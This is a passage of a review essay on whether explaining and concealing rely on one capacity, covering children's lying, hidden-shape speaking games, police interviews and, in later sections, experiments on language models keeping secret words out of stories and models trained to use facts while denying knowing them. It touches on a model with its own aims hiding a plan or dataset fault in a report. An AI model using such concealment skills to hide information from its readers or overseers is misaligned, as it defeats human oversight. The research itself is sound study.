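In *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* (2024), Gao, Chen and colleagues tested whether similar training would affect older children's polite lies. They gave nine- and ten-year-olds a disappointing present, such as a crumpled piece of paper, and the giver asked how they liked it. All 66 children in the final sample had answered honestly. Then 32 had four weekly lessons on stories about what characters believe and intend, while the other 34 read stories about physical events.

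| | Before | Two weeks after | Six months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding minds (0–8), trained | 3.88 | 6.47 | 3.81 |
| Understanding minds (0–8), untrained | 3.88 | 3.52 | 4.12 |
| Polite lying (0–2), trained | 0 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Polite lying (0–2), untrained | 0 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

A child scored one point for a polite lie and another for following it with a plausible explanation. The training raised both scores, but neither gain lasted six months.

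The lessons also gave examples of lying. In one story, a girl who wants a turn on a swing lies to get the friend who is using it to go home. In another, a rich beggar pretends to be poor. The children may have learned lying as a tactic without understanding minds any better. The two groups also had different teachers, which could have affected the results. Gao and colleagues call for replications with larger samples and preregistered analyses.

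Both training experiments found that children lied more after learning about minds. Neither tested whether the same children also became better at explaining things or answering objections, which the hypothesis of one capacity with two uses also predicts.

### Lies that help somebody else

Selfish and kind lies both conceal something, but a kind lie is friendly towards the listener or helps a third person. If the two kinds used different abilities, theory of mind might predict one but not the other. Wang and colleagues cite two meta-analyses from 2021 that found correlations of 0.17 and 0.23 between theory of mind and lying, so differences in theory of mind account for only 3% to 5% of the variation in lying. One of the meta-analyses found correlations of similar size for kind and antisocial lies.

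In *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), 109 children aged three to five played the hiding game to win prizes for an absent child whose photograph they had seen. After adjustment for age, the number of lies correlated with understanding false belief (0.27) and with the ability to say what a character in a story felt (0.29). The children's own feelings about the story were not retained in the final analysis. Their lying apparently depended more on understanding the other person than on sharing that person's emotions.

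The three studies used such similar games that we can compare how often children lied:

| Study | Who gained from the lie | Average age | Lies in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, first test | The child | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues, second test | The child | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues, third test | The child | 4.5 | 8.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, first test | The child | 4.5 | 4.2 |
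| Wang and colleagues, second test | The child | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, third test | The child | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, three-year-olds | Another child | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, four-year-olds | Another child | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, five-year-olds | Another child | 5.6 | 6.7 |

At around four and a half, children who were new to the game lied roughly as often for another child as for themselves. Children of the same age who were playing for the third time lied twice as often as first-time players. The samples may have differed in other ways, but practice probably explains much of the rise in the two longitudinal studies. As in the sticker game, children could learn the winning move without thinking about the experimenter's beliefs. A skill that predicts later lying may partly predict how quickly children learn that move.

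Lies can also benefit both players, as in the cooperative sticker game of Tsoi and colleagues. In *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 96 four- and five-year-olds play two versions of the game against another child, for four rounds each. The children lied 2.67 times on average when both players gained and 2.04 times when only the liar did.

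Kang and colleagues did not measure theory of mind, so they cannot show that the two kinds of lie use the same skills. But the same children told both, so the difference cannot come from one group being better at understanding minds, and more likely comes from the children's attitude to the lie. When they later watched puppets play the game, they were more likely to judge an untrue statement to be true if both puppets gained. This fits the suggestion that children see pointing to the empty cup as a helpful hint to a partner. Kang and colleagues also report that both age groups lied more often than chance in the selfish game, which is puzzling because an average of 2.04 lies in four rounds is about what random pointing would give.

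A liar often has to answer further questions. In a common test, an adult leaves a child alone with a hidden toy, then asks whether the child peeked and what the toy might be. A child who denies peeking but confidently names the toy gives the lie away, which is a form of leakage. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* (2022) reviews research in which knowledge access predicted peeking, understanding false belief predicted denying it, and understanding second-order beliefs predicted avoiding leakage. Not all studies agree, but Wang and colleagues report that theory of mind correlates much more strongly with keeping up a lie than with telling one.

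Keeping up a polite lie also seems to depend on understanding second-order beliefs. Gao and colleagues cite a study in which schoolchildren who understood such beliefs were better at maintaining polite lies, but not significantly more likely to tell them. Zhao and colleagues cite other studies that link working memory to keeping up lies, but not to telling them. Harder lies, kind or not, thus appear to require memory and further reasoning about the same listener.

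### Considerate and manipulative children

Ronald, Happé and colleagues (2005), in *Nice and nasty theory of mind in preschool children*, asked whether the considerate and manipulative uses of theory of mind have the same causes. Over 5,000 parents of twins reported on their children's behaviour after their second, third and fourth birthdays, including nice behaviours such as being considerate and nasty ones such as blaming others. A factor analysis, which looks for behaviours that tend to occur in the same children, produced four groups. Ronald and colleagues interpreted them as nice and nasty behaviour that requires theory of mind, and nice and nasty behaviour that does not.

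Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share half on average, so if identical twins are more alike in some behaviour, genes probably contribute to it. In this study, genes moderately influenced both the nice and the nasty behaviour that requires theory of mind, and the children's environment also mattered. But the two kinds of behaviour had partly different causes, which looks like evidence that getting along with people and getting the better of them are separate capacities.

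Parents, however, report what their children do, not what they could do. Suppose that a single ability helps children both to be considerate and to manipulate, so that

- considerate behaviour = ability + kindness
- manipulative behaviour = ability + spite

If ability, kindness and spite are independent, and kindness and spite each have four times the variance of ability, the two kinds of behaviour correlate at 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. They would look almost unrelated even though every child used the same ability for both. The genes that affect kindness and spite would also give the behaviours partly different causes. Ronald and colleagues accept that their results could reflect temperament rather than two cognitive abilities.

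It is also hard to tell from a parent's report whether a behaviour requires theory of mind. A two-year-old who says "he did it" may be trying to make her parent believe something false, or may just be repeating words that got her out of trouble last time.

Children with better theory of mind lie more, but probably not out of hostility. Wang and colleagues cite reviews that found such children more helpful, more popular and less aggressive. Even so, a child may lie often because she understands people well or because she has few scruples. Wang and colleagues also note that lying for gain is fairly stable in individual children and has been linked to persistent antisocial behaviour, whereas lying to cover up a misdeed depends more on the situation.

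Children with some developmental or behavioural conditions might provide a sharper test. Zhao and colleagues recommend studying lying in children with impaired theory of mind or executive function. If concealment requires extra self-control, a child who understands minds but has poor self-control should explain well but lie badly. If explaining and lying depend on the same model of the observer, a child who struggles to understand what others believe should have trouble with both.

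To find out whether anticipating objections and anticipating detection are separate capacities, psychologists would have to test the same children on both. They would also have to separate ability from motivation. If autistic children rarely lied, for example, they might have difficulty understanding other people's beliefs, or they might prefer to tell the truth. Similarly, a bully who is good at manipulating classmates but never helps them may not want to help. The bully would be evidence for separate capacities only if they tried to explain things well and did badly.

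### Explaining, objecting and holding back

Children start to adapt their explanations to what others know at about the age when many start to lie. In *Preschoolers use common ground in their justificatory reasoning with peers* (Köymen, Mammen and Tomasello, 2016), pairs of three-year-olds and of five-year-olds learned about an imaginary animal, the selk, which eats rocks. They then had to agree on what it needed. Children who had learned about it together tended to say only "rocks". Those who had learned about it separately more often explained that selks eat rocks, because they could not assume that their partner knew. Even three-year-olds adapted to what their partner had seen or heard. This kind of understanding marginally predicted lying in the study by Zhao and colleagues.

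Children learn to make useful objections later. Köymen and Tomasello (2020), in *The early ontogeny of reason-giving*, describe an experiment in which two children had to choose something for a girl who was walking to school in the rain. One child secretly knew that the umbrella was broken and that the rain boots had polka dots. Five-year-olds objected if their partner suggested the umbrella, but they didn't object to the boots for having dots. Three-year-olds did not distinguish useful objections from useless ones. After practice in discussing counter-arguments, however, three-year-olds produced more of them, so they may have lacked experience more than ability.

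Those children objected after hearing a suggestion, but the researcher has to foresee what her reviewer will think. *Children's developing theory of mind and pedagogical evidence selection*, by Bass, Gopnik and colleagues, reports an experiment closer to the researcher's task. Children learned that red blocks made a toy light up. A visitor who had seen only a red square work concluded that the toy needed square blocks. The child then put a red square and a red circle on the toy together, it lit up, and the visitor asked why.

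To correct the visitor's mistake, the child had to point to the circle. Seventy-five percent of the four-year-olds did so, compared with 50% of the three-year-olds, which is no better than chance. When the visitor had correctly concluded that red blocks worked, only 45% of the four-year-olds pointed to the block she had not seen. So the four-year-olds were probably responding to her false belief and not just showing her something new, though the difference between 75% and 45% narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

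In a second experiment, children picked a block to show to someone with this kind of false belief. Those who passed most of a set of false-belief tests chose the right block 58% of the time, compared with 28% for those who failed. This is a correlation of 0.31 between understanding beliefs and explaining well. With 60 children, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.52, so theory of mind may predict explaining about as well as it predicts lying.

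Bass and colleagues also gave 22 children who had failed the false-belief tests six weeks of practice in choosing evidence for a learner. The children got better at teaching, but their false-belief scores improved no more than those of children who had no practice (0.41 points out of 3, compared with 0.56). Teaching well may depend on understanding beliefs, but practice in teaching may do little to improve that understanding.

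These correlations suggest why it is hard to test directly whether good explainers are also good liars. Suppose the two skills are connected only through theory of mind, which correlates at 0.3 with explaining and 0.2 with lying. If the tests measure theory of mind perfectly, explaining and lying should correlate at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If only half of the variation in test scores reflects real differences in theory of mind, they should correlate at 0.06/0.5 = 0.12. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a correlation, researchers would need about 2,200 children in the first case and 540 in the second, so a study of 100 could easily miss a shared capacity.

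An easier approach is to test whether children can use the same materials to teach and to deceive. Bass and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Marjorie Rhodes and others with a toy that worked with any block. Children aged three to six chose two blocks to demonstrate the toy to a puppet that had never seen it. The experimenter asked some children to show the puppet how the toy really worked, and others to trick it into thinking that only red blocks would work. The children chose blocks that suited their instructions. Two blocks of different colours would reveal the truth, while two red ones would support the trick. In both cases, the child had to consider what the puppet would conclude.

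The experimenter told the children to trick the puppet, so the results depended little on whether they were willing to deceive. Their task closely resembles the researcher's decision about which analyses to put in her paper. But the puppet asked no questions and couldn't look for more evidence, so the children needed none of the harder skills of keeping something hidden.

Domberg, Köymen and Tomasello (2018), in *Children's reasoning with peers in cooperative and competitive contexts*, studied whether children withhold information without being told to. Pairs of five-year-olds and pairs of seven-year-olds placed toy animals in a zoo and had to give reasons. Each child owned half of the zoo. In the cooperative game, both children won prizes if they found good homes for the animals. In the competitive game, only the child with more animals won. Both age groups gave more reasons when cooperating,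 and their reasons favoured their own half less often. When competing, seven-year-olds also argued against putting animals in the other child's half, while five-year-olds mostly argued for their own.

The children who competed might have overlooked the arguments that favoured their rival, or known them and kept quiet. Domberg and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 72 new pairs. They taught one child in each pair three unusual arguments, for example that a bear should live near an alarm clock so it would know when to stop hibernating. That child then played with a partner who had not heard the arguments and who now owned the half with the alarm clock. Repeating an argument would help both children in the cooperative game, but only the partner in the competitive one.

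Seven-year-olds repeated fewer of the arguments when they were competing (p = 0.010). Most of those who competed withheld only one, which could be enough to win. Five-year-olds repeated few arguments in either game and showed no such difference (p = 0.62), although many children that age will lie about a sticker. Like the researcher with her exclusions, the seven-year-olds disclosed or withheld the same facts depending on what they stood to gain.

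However, a child could withhold an argument without thinking about what a rival knows, just by following the rule "don't say anything that helps the other side". Competition may also have made the children less talkative, since they gave fewer reasons in the first study too. But competition doesn't always have this effect. When Domberg, Tomasello and Köymen (2021) had groups of children compete, the children engaged more with one another's reasoning while decorating a house and less while decorating a zoo.

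## Experiments on keeping information from a listener

The seven-year-olds who kept an argument from their rivals only had to leave it out. It is harder to talk about something closely connected to a secret without revealing the secret. If the researcher writes that her "final sample" was 188 people, a careful reviewer may wonder what the sample was before it was final. Her knowledge of the other 12 people influenced her wording, even though she knows the reviewer has never heard of them.

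Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether knowing which information others lack is enough to avoid revealing it to them. They ask people or language models to withhold a piece of information while talking or writing about something else, then have a listener or reader try to work out what it was.

### The small triangle

In *Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!* (Wardlow Lane, Groisman and Ferreira, 2006), speakers described shapes to a listener. Before each description, the speaker hid one shape from the listener. Sometimes the speaker hid a large triangle and then had to describe a smaller one. The listener could see only one triangle, so "the triangle" would have been enough. A speaker who said "the small triangle" gave away that a larger one was hidden.

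*Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication* (Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which both players earned points when the listener picked the right shape, and the listener could earn more by guessing the hidden one. Half the time, the experimenters told speakers to keep the hidden shape secret. Speakers referred to it more often with that instruction than without it.

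These slips were rare but revealing. Kaland, Krahmer and Swerts (2011), in *Salient in the mind, salient in prosody*, report that speakers mentioned size in about 10% of descriptions when the hidden shape differed in size, and in about 0.9% when it didn't. Imagine a listener who thinks the two cases equally likely. After hearing "small", the listener should put the chance that the hidden shape differs in size at

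0.1 / (0.1 + 0.009) ≈ 0.92.

If the listener hears only "the triangle", the figure is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.991) ≈ 0.48, so they have learned almost nothing. The word "small" is revealing only because speakers hardly ever use it when they see no difference in size.

Kaland and colleagues repeated the experiment with 42 Dutch students and added colour differences:

| | Size word when sizes differed | Colour word when colours differed |
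|---|---|---|
| One shape hidden, no instruction | 36% | 56% |
| One shape hidden, told to conceal it | 52% | 69% |
| Nothing hidden | 65% | 78% |

The instruction didn't lead speakers to use more colour words when only the sizes differed, or more size words when only the colours differed, so it did not just make them wordier. It also led them to say the revealing adjective at a higher pitch, relative to the noun, than when nothing was hidden, and 13 other people who heard the recordings found it more prominent. But these speakers used many needless adjectives anyway, so the listener could learn less from a single "small" than in the original game.

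Speakers might have revealed the shape because they didn't care about hiding it, so Liersch and Wardlow Lane (2012), in *Can you keep a secret?*, offered them money to keep it confidential. Speakers leaked most when they were both told to keep the shape secret and offered money to do so, even though they did worse because their partners used the information. Speakers were therefore probably willing to keep the secret.

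Kaland and colleagues explain the effect with Daniel Wegner's theory of ironic processes. On this theory, one mental process carries out a plan while another monitors for failures, which requires keeping the forbidden thing in mind. The best-known example is trying not to think about a white bear. Slepian, Oikawa and Smyth (2014), in *Suppressing Thoughts of Evaluation*, note that people who try this still think about white bears, though less than people told to think about them. A speaker who keeps reminding herself not to mention the large triangle will find it hard not to see the other triangle as small.

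### Reminding speakers what the listener sees

The speakers had put up the barrier themselves, but they may have lost track of what was behind it by the time they spoke. Damen and colleagues tested whether a reminder would help. Before each description, some speakers had to pick out the three shapes the listener could see. Others had to pick out the four they could see themselves, and the rest answered no question. In a second experiment, the experimenter checked each answer and confirmed it aloud.

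| Speakers' task before describing | Needless revealing words, 90 pairs | Needless revealing words, 103 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out what the listener sees | 45% | 28% |
| Pick out what they see themselves | 29% | 39% |
| No question | 50% | 32% |

None of the differences between speakers who answered a question and speakers who answered none was statistically significant. People who had just shown that they knew what the listener could see still referred to what the listener couldn't see in 45% of their descriptions in the first experiment and 28% in the second. But the estimates are very imprecise. For one comparison in the first experiment, the results are compatible with anything from the reminder dividing the odds of a leak by 20 to multiplying them by more than 100.

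These speakers also had no reason to avoid the extra words, since nobody had asked them to conceal anything and every listener found every shape. In the first experiment, 59 of the 90 speakers either always mentioned the difference or never used an adjective at all, so many were probably following a habit. The experiments show that knowing what someone can't see doesn't automatically change how people talk, but they leave open whether speakers would ignore the reminder if they were trying to keep a secret. Settling that would require giving speakers both the reminder and the instruction to conceal.

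Long, Horton and colleagues (2018), in *Individual differences in switching and inhibition predict perspective-taking across the lifespan*, had people aged 17 to 84 describe shapes that sometimes had a larger or smaller match that only they could see. Inhibitory control and the ability to switch attention predicted how well they did.

A person who takes others' perspectives well in one task may not do so in another. *Perspective taking in comprehension, production, and memory* compared how well the same people described things to others, understood what others said, and wrote cues to remind themselves of things later. Performance on the three tasks was only weakly correlated, and working memory predicted performance on the speaking task. All three tasks were cooperative, and none involved a secret. If the correlations are weak even among these tasks, a weak correlation between answering objections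 and concealing things would be poor evidence that the two depend on separate capacities.

### What suspects think the interviewer knows

The listener in the triangle game can learn about the hidden shape only from what the speaker says. A police interviewer, by contrast, may already have evidence and not mention it. Suppose a thief has taken a purse from a bag, and the interviewer has his fingerprints from the bag but asks only what he did that afternoon. If the thief says he never went near the bag, he contradicts evidence he didn't know about. An innocent person who had moved the bag to reach a shelf would probably say so.

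An interviewing technique called the Strategic Use of Evidence takes advantage of this difference. According to *Police officers use of evidence to elicit admissions*, interviewers hold back the evidence until the suspect has given an account and ruled out other explanations for the evidence. Guilty suspects who deny everything typically contradict evidence they don't know about, while innocent suspects do so much less. *Interviewing strategically to elicit admissions* traces the technique to research in which innocent suspects talked freely and guilty ones withheld critical information. A review by Pérez-Campos Mayoral, Severino and Deeb (2025) concludes that the technique is effective both for detecting lies and for getting information.

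Much of this research uses mock suspects. In *Guilty and innocent suspects' strategies during police interrogations* (Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall, 2007), 82 police trainees, only some of whom had learned the technique, interviewed 82 mock suspects. Volunteers who pretend to be guilty don't risk prison, so they may be less nervous than real criminals or plan their stories less carefully.

The thief may understand well how the interviewer thinks. He contradicts the evidence because he is wrong about what she knows. Someone with excellent theory of mind who didn't know there were fingerprints could make the same mistake.

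Guilty suspects also seem to know how innocent people behave. *How Awareness of Possible Evidence Induces Forthcoming Counter-Interrogation Strategies* (Luke, Dawson and colleagues, 2014) proposes that suspects choose what to say according to what they think the interviewer knows. A University of Gothenburg news item, *Strategic presentation of evidence makes criminal suspects reveal more information*, describes a doctoral thesis in which guilty people, trying to appear innocent, withheld less once the interviewer presented evidence. They apparently realised that an innocent person would have talked.

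But *What to reveal and what to conceal?* (2021) did not find this flexibility. Its guilty suspects talked about harmless parts of the crime and withheld the incriminating parts, no matter what evidence the interviewer disclosed. The researchers hadn't expected this, so they ran a second study with 216 participants and got the same result. They conclude that suspects consider how much disclosing each piece of information would hurt them. A suspect can do that without considering what the interviewer knows, just as a child can follow the rule of saying nothing that helps the other side. So at least some guilty suspects seem to follow a simple rule about what to conceal, and they can get caught when the interviewer already knows what they are hiding.

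### How visible people think their lies are

Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec (1998), in *The illusion of transparency*, found that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. In one version of the experiment, one of five people told a lie and an audience tried to identify the liar. The blog You Are Not So Smart (2010) reports that half of the liars thought they had been caught, though only a quarter were. Guessing at random would catch a fifth of the liars.

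Gilovich and colleagues think that people begin from their own experience and don't adjust enough for the fact that others don't share it. A liar feels her heart pounding and finds it hard to believe that nobody else can tell.

Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003) found that negotiators who wanted to conceal their preferences overestimated how well their partners could read them. Experienced negotiators who wanted to convey some of their preferences did the same. A third study ruled out the explanation that the negotiators were simply assuming others knew what they knew.

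This matching error suggests that both groups of negotiators used the same slightly faulty model of the other side, although two separate systems could also produce the same error. The error has opposite effects in practice. A researcher who wants to be open about her exclusions may think one vague remark has made them clear, while one who is hiding them may worry about a table that nobody would question.

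Giving too much weight to one's own view can explain both results, although the triangle game seems at first to show the opposite because its speakers gave away more than they meant to. The large triangle is so obvious to the speaker that she describes the other one by comparison with it, while the liar assumes her lie shows because it is so obvious to her.

### Stories that give away a secret word

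In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) tested whether seven language models could keep a secret word out of their writing. They gave each model a word, such as "violin" or "patience", and asked it to write a short story without mentioning the word or hinting at it. A reader, usually the same model in a separate conversation, then had to pick which of two stories, written with different secret words, went with a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

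The main experiment used 15 secret words, with one story for each, which made 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs of stories. The reader judged each pair in both orders and for both words, giving 105 × 2 × 2 = 420 choices per model. Some readers favoured whichever story came first, and using both orders ensures that a reader that always picks the first story is right exactly half the time.

No story ever contained its secret word. But when Claude Opus 4.6 had the word "lighthouse", it wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens. The readers did better than chance with five of the seven models:

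| Writer | Told not to reveal the word | Told to actively hide it | Actively hiding, answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 74.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 91.2% |

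In the "actively hide" condition, Holtzman and West told the models not to let anyone guess the word and to avoid themes, images or words associated with it. The readers did much worse than chance with six of the models. When the secret word was "patience", for example, Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at more than ninety, so a reader looking for patience will usually pick the other story.

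A reader who is wrong 91% of the time is still picking up a signal, because anyone who knows this can reverse the answers and be right 91% of the time. To a reader who knew to reverse the answers, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed more when they actively hid the word than when they followed the milder instruction. For Opus, reversing the answers gave 75% accuracy, compared with 78% under the milder instruction. But active hiding made the word much harder to name outright. With up to 20 guesses and no list of candidates, readers found it in 45 of 210 attempts under the milder instruction and in only 2 of 210 when the models were actively hiding it.

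Holtzman and West briefly mention that DeepSeek is an exception. Its score when actively hiding the word was 47.5%, no different from chance, and telling the reader to look for signs of avoidance didn't help (48.3%). The same advice raised the score to 59.5% for Opus and 69.8% for Grok. DeepSeek's result is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that language models can only write towards a secret or away from it.

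The statistical tests also make the results look more certain than they are, because they treated every choice as independent. Each story appeared in 14 pairs and 56 of the 420 choices, so a single story with an obvious lighthouse in it could produce dozens of correct answers. Better evidence for the main finding is that it also appeared with different words. When the nouns were drawn at random from a list of common English words, readers were right 60% to 70% of the time for the four models that had leaked most.

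Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their words 87% of the time, while DeepSeek itself did so 78% of the time, so the readers were not just recognising their own habits. Holtzman and West did not formally test human readers.

### The missing comparison

For a story to give nothing away, a writer with the secret must be exactly as likely to produce it as a writer without one:

*P*(story | secret) = *P*(story | no secret)

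The right-hand side is the innocent baseline. Writers with nothing to hide mention patience now and then, so a writer who never mentions it stands out as surely as one who mentions it constantly. In the triangle game, the innocent baseline is "the triangle", which the speaker would have said if there had been no larger triangle.

When told to actively hide a word, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about lighthouses in 10 or 11 of its 15 stories, even though the hidden word varied. When the word was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room instead. Someone who knew of this habit and saw a story without a lighthouse could narrow the 15 possible words down to four or five, including "lighthouse".

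Short jokes did not help readers match words to texts, with scores of 46% to 55% for all five models tested. Several models told much the same joke whatever the secret was. For 11 of the 15 words, Opus asked why scientists don't trust atoms and answered that they make up everything. This hid the word, but in all 15 runs without a secret, Opus told a different joke, about a man asking a librarian for books on paranoia. A reader who knew this could tell from the atom joke that Opus had a secret.

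Holtzman and West attribute the result for jokes to a lack of variety. A five-to-eight-paragraph story requires many choices of setting, character and imagery, and each can carry a trace of the withheld information. Long jokes helped readers about as much as stories did for Sonnet (72%) and DeepSeek (70%), and five-paragraph essays helped only for Llama (71%).

The models may have been able to recognise the innocent baseline without using it. In another test, the reader had to tell a story written with a secret word from one written without any, and Opus chose correctly 80% of the time when reading its own stories. The writer also knew the secret word, so it had much of what it needed to spot the same signs, but it didn't compare what it was writing with what it would otherwise have written. This fits the view that working out the innocent baseline is another use of an ordinary observer model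 rather than a separate ability. It doesn't prove that view, because the reader had two finished stories to compare and the writer had none.

People can do better than the triangle game suggests when they have time to choose their words. *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested people and language models on a game in which one message has to inform an ally without informing an outsider, a task much like that of Kulkarni and colleagues' delivery truck. The player sees about a dozen words from one category and knows which of them is secret. The ally also knows the secret and has to pick out the player's message from among five decoys. The outsider has to guess the secret word from the message. For example, if the secret word is "hat", the message "rabbit" makes sense to someone already thinking of hats but gives little away to anyone else.

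Avsian and Heck score utility and leakage so that random guessing gives 0 and perfect guessing gives 100. If there are 12 words and the outsider gives the secret a 50% chance, leakage is

(0.5 − 1/12) / (1 − 1/12) ≈ 0.45, or 45 on their scale.

The overall score for a message is utility × (1 − leakage), with both as fractions. These are some of the averages:

| | Utility | Leakage | Overall score |
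|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 34 | 59 |
| Gemma 3 27B, the best model | 92 | 59 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99 | 75 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 69 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 50 | 21 |
| A synonym for the category | 31 | 8 | 28 |

Most of the models were about as good as people at informing the ally but much worse at keeping the outsider uninformed. Seven of the nine models scored lower overall than a message that only restated the category. However, other language models played the ally and the outsider, and on the outsider's task their answers matched the most common human answer only two-thirds of the time.

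The comparison with people also depends on the task. In the triangle game, speakers had to describe a shape aloud, and a single adjective could slip out. In the word game, the task itself was to find a message that the two listeners would understand differently. People evidently can work out what an outsider will infer, but they don't always do so while they are busy saying something else.

### Weak self-control, priming and lack of practice

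Poor self-control explains only part of these results. Damen and colleagues cite research in which speakers leaked more when they had too little mental capacity left to correct themselves, and Long and colleagues found that inhibitory control helps. But speakers in the triangle game leaked more when they were trying to hold something back. If poor self-control were the only cause, they should have leaked most when they weren't trying, so the attempt itself must draw their attention to the secret. The word itself never appeared in any of the language models' stories.

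For the models, mentioning the word in the prompt may have been enough to put its theme into the story. When Holtzman and West told the models only "your word is violin", or another word, and didn't mention secrecy, readers correctly matched 97% to 100% of the stories from four of the five main models. Telling the model not to reveal the word lowered this by 20 to 27 percentage points for three of the four, and from 99% to 42% for GPT-5.4. For Opus, the fifth model, readers matched 78% of the stories with or without that instruction.

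Holtzman and West also changed what some models revealed by telling them to focus on a word other than the secret one. Readers could then match Llama's stories to the secret word only 51% of the time, but to the other word 71% of the time.

The results by model size support the same explanation. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters leaked nothing that readers could detect, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. In the Gemma family, the score rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83% or 84% at 12 and 27 billion. If the models leaked because they couldn't work out what a reader would infer, the more capable ones should have leaked less. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models are better at keeping track of the prompt throughout a long text, which gives the secret more chances to influence what they write.

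Priming is therefore the best explanation of how the secret gets into the stories. But a model told "your word is violin" may take this as a request to write about violins, so the scores near 100% may overstate how much a word would influence a story just by being in the prompt. Holtzman and West could have tested this by including the word for an unrelated reason, such as the name of a previous user's file.

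Priming also doesn't explain why the models left the traces in, or why most of them overcorrected when told to avoid them. A writer who compared the story with the innocent baseline could have noticed either mistake. The speakers could have noticed theirs with a similar comparison. Hiding the large triangle drew their attention to it, and they didn't check whether they would have said "small" if the triangle hadn't been there.

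Lack of practice is harder to rule out. People spend much more time trying to be understood than trying to describe one triangle while hiding another. *Not saying what's on your mind*, a dissertation from the University of California, San Diego, reports that the experiment with payments presented the game as buying and selling, a more familiar setting for withholding information. The sellers still leaked more when they were instructed and paid to keep quiet. But a familiar setting doesn't provide practice with feedback. Damen and colleagues cite an experiment in which speakers learned to adapt their descriptions after listeners said what they needed to know.

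The models had no feedback on their stories. Training can teach a model to withhold a fact when someone asks about it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact, such as a secret word or the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. But this gave the models no practice in writing a text that looks as if nothing is being withheld. Reasoning before writing does not replace such practice, at least in the word game. When GPT-5.4 reasoned first, its utility rose from 63 to 84, but its leakage also rose from 50 to 68, so its overall score hardly changed.

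The models in these experiments were following instructions to keep a harmless word secret, and nobody lost anything if they succeeded. In the terms of the earlier table, this was concealment without a real adversary. The results don't show whether a model with aims of its own would try harder, or whether trying harder would help, which it didn't for the speakers who were paid. A real secret, such as a plan or a fault in a dataset, may also leave more or fewer traces in a report on something else than a single word does.

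We also can't tell from the stories whether a model considered its readers. The milder instruction didn't mention a reader, and a model can obey the stronger one just by choosing a distant topic. Opus could have written about the smashed plate because it worked out what a reader would look for, or because it picked something unlike patience.

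## Measurements inside brains and language models

We can't tell from a story about a smashed plate whether its writer thought about the reader. Measurements inside a brain or a language model might reveal this, because they can show which parts are active while a person or model explains or hides a fact. Suppose a scanner recorded the researcher's brain as she wrote both versions of her paper, one that disclosed the 12 exclusions and one that left them out. We couldn't safely conclude that she used one capacity just because the same region became active both times. Nor, if another region became active only when she left the exclusions out, could we safely conclude that concealment requires something extra.

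Most brain imaging studies of people use functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nerve cells. Each point in the image covers a cube about three millimetres wide, containing hundreds of thousands of cells. Different computations can take place in the same cube, so activity there during two tasks doesn't prove that both tasks use the same computation.

Extra activity is ambiguous too, because brain regions are often more active when a task is harder. *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior* (Muñoz García, Gil-Gómez de Liaño and Pascual-Ezama, 2023) reviews evidence that lying takes more effort than telling the truth. In several studies people answered more slowly when they lied, and in one of these, people with better inhibitory control slowed down less. Another study found no such delay and no link with inhibitory control, so the extra effort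 may depend on the task. There is also evidence that self-control helps some people to be dishonest and others to be honest, depending on which comes naturally to them. Activity in regions involved in self-control may therefore only show that someone is going against a habit.

To find brain activity specific to concealment, scientists would have to compare concealment with an equally hard honest task. The researcher could hide her exclusions during one scan and answer a difficult objection during another.

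### Cartoons of cooperation and deception

Lissek and colleagues scanned 13 people as they looked at cartoons in which two characters cooperated, one character deceived another, or two cooperated to deceive a third. Participants looked at each four-picture cartoon for 15 seconds, then had 12 seconds to think about each of two questions, one about what a character had in mind and one about what another character expected. For comparison, they also saw the pictures in jumbled order and answered questions about details such as the colour of the background.

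Both cooperation and deception engaged the temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind each ear that many studies link to thinking about beliefs. Deception also engaged parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, and the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead. Cooperation and deception therefore seem to share some core processes, with deception using additional ones for concealment.

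Lissek and colleagues' statistical evidence is weak. They accepted a difference if it reached p < 0.02 at 15 or more neighbouring points, without correcting for the number of points they tested. Among 10,000 points with no real difference, about 200 would reach p < 0.02 by chance. Requiring 15 neighbours removes many of these false alarms but not all, because neighbouring points tend to vary together. In a follow-up test, they compared average activity in a few regions, but they had picked those regions because they already differed. They also report that medial prefrontal activity was greater during deception than during cooperation, with p < 0.01. With 13 people, however, their *t* value of 2.54 gives a one-sided p of about 0.013 and a two-sided p of about 0.026.

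The participants read stories about deception, knowing both sides, and had nothing to hide themselves. They therefore didn't have to hold back a true answer or work out how an innocent person would behave. Afterwards they answered every question about the stories correctly, so they understood them all, but they may have found some harder than others.

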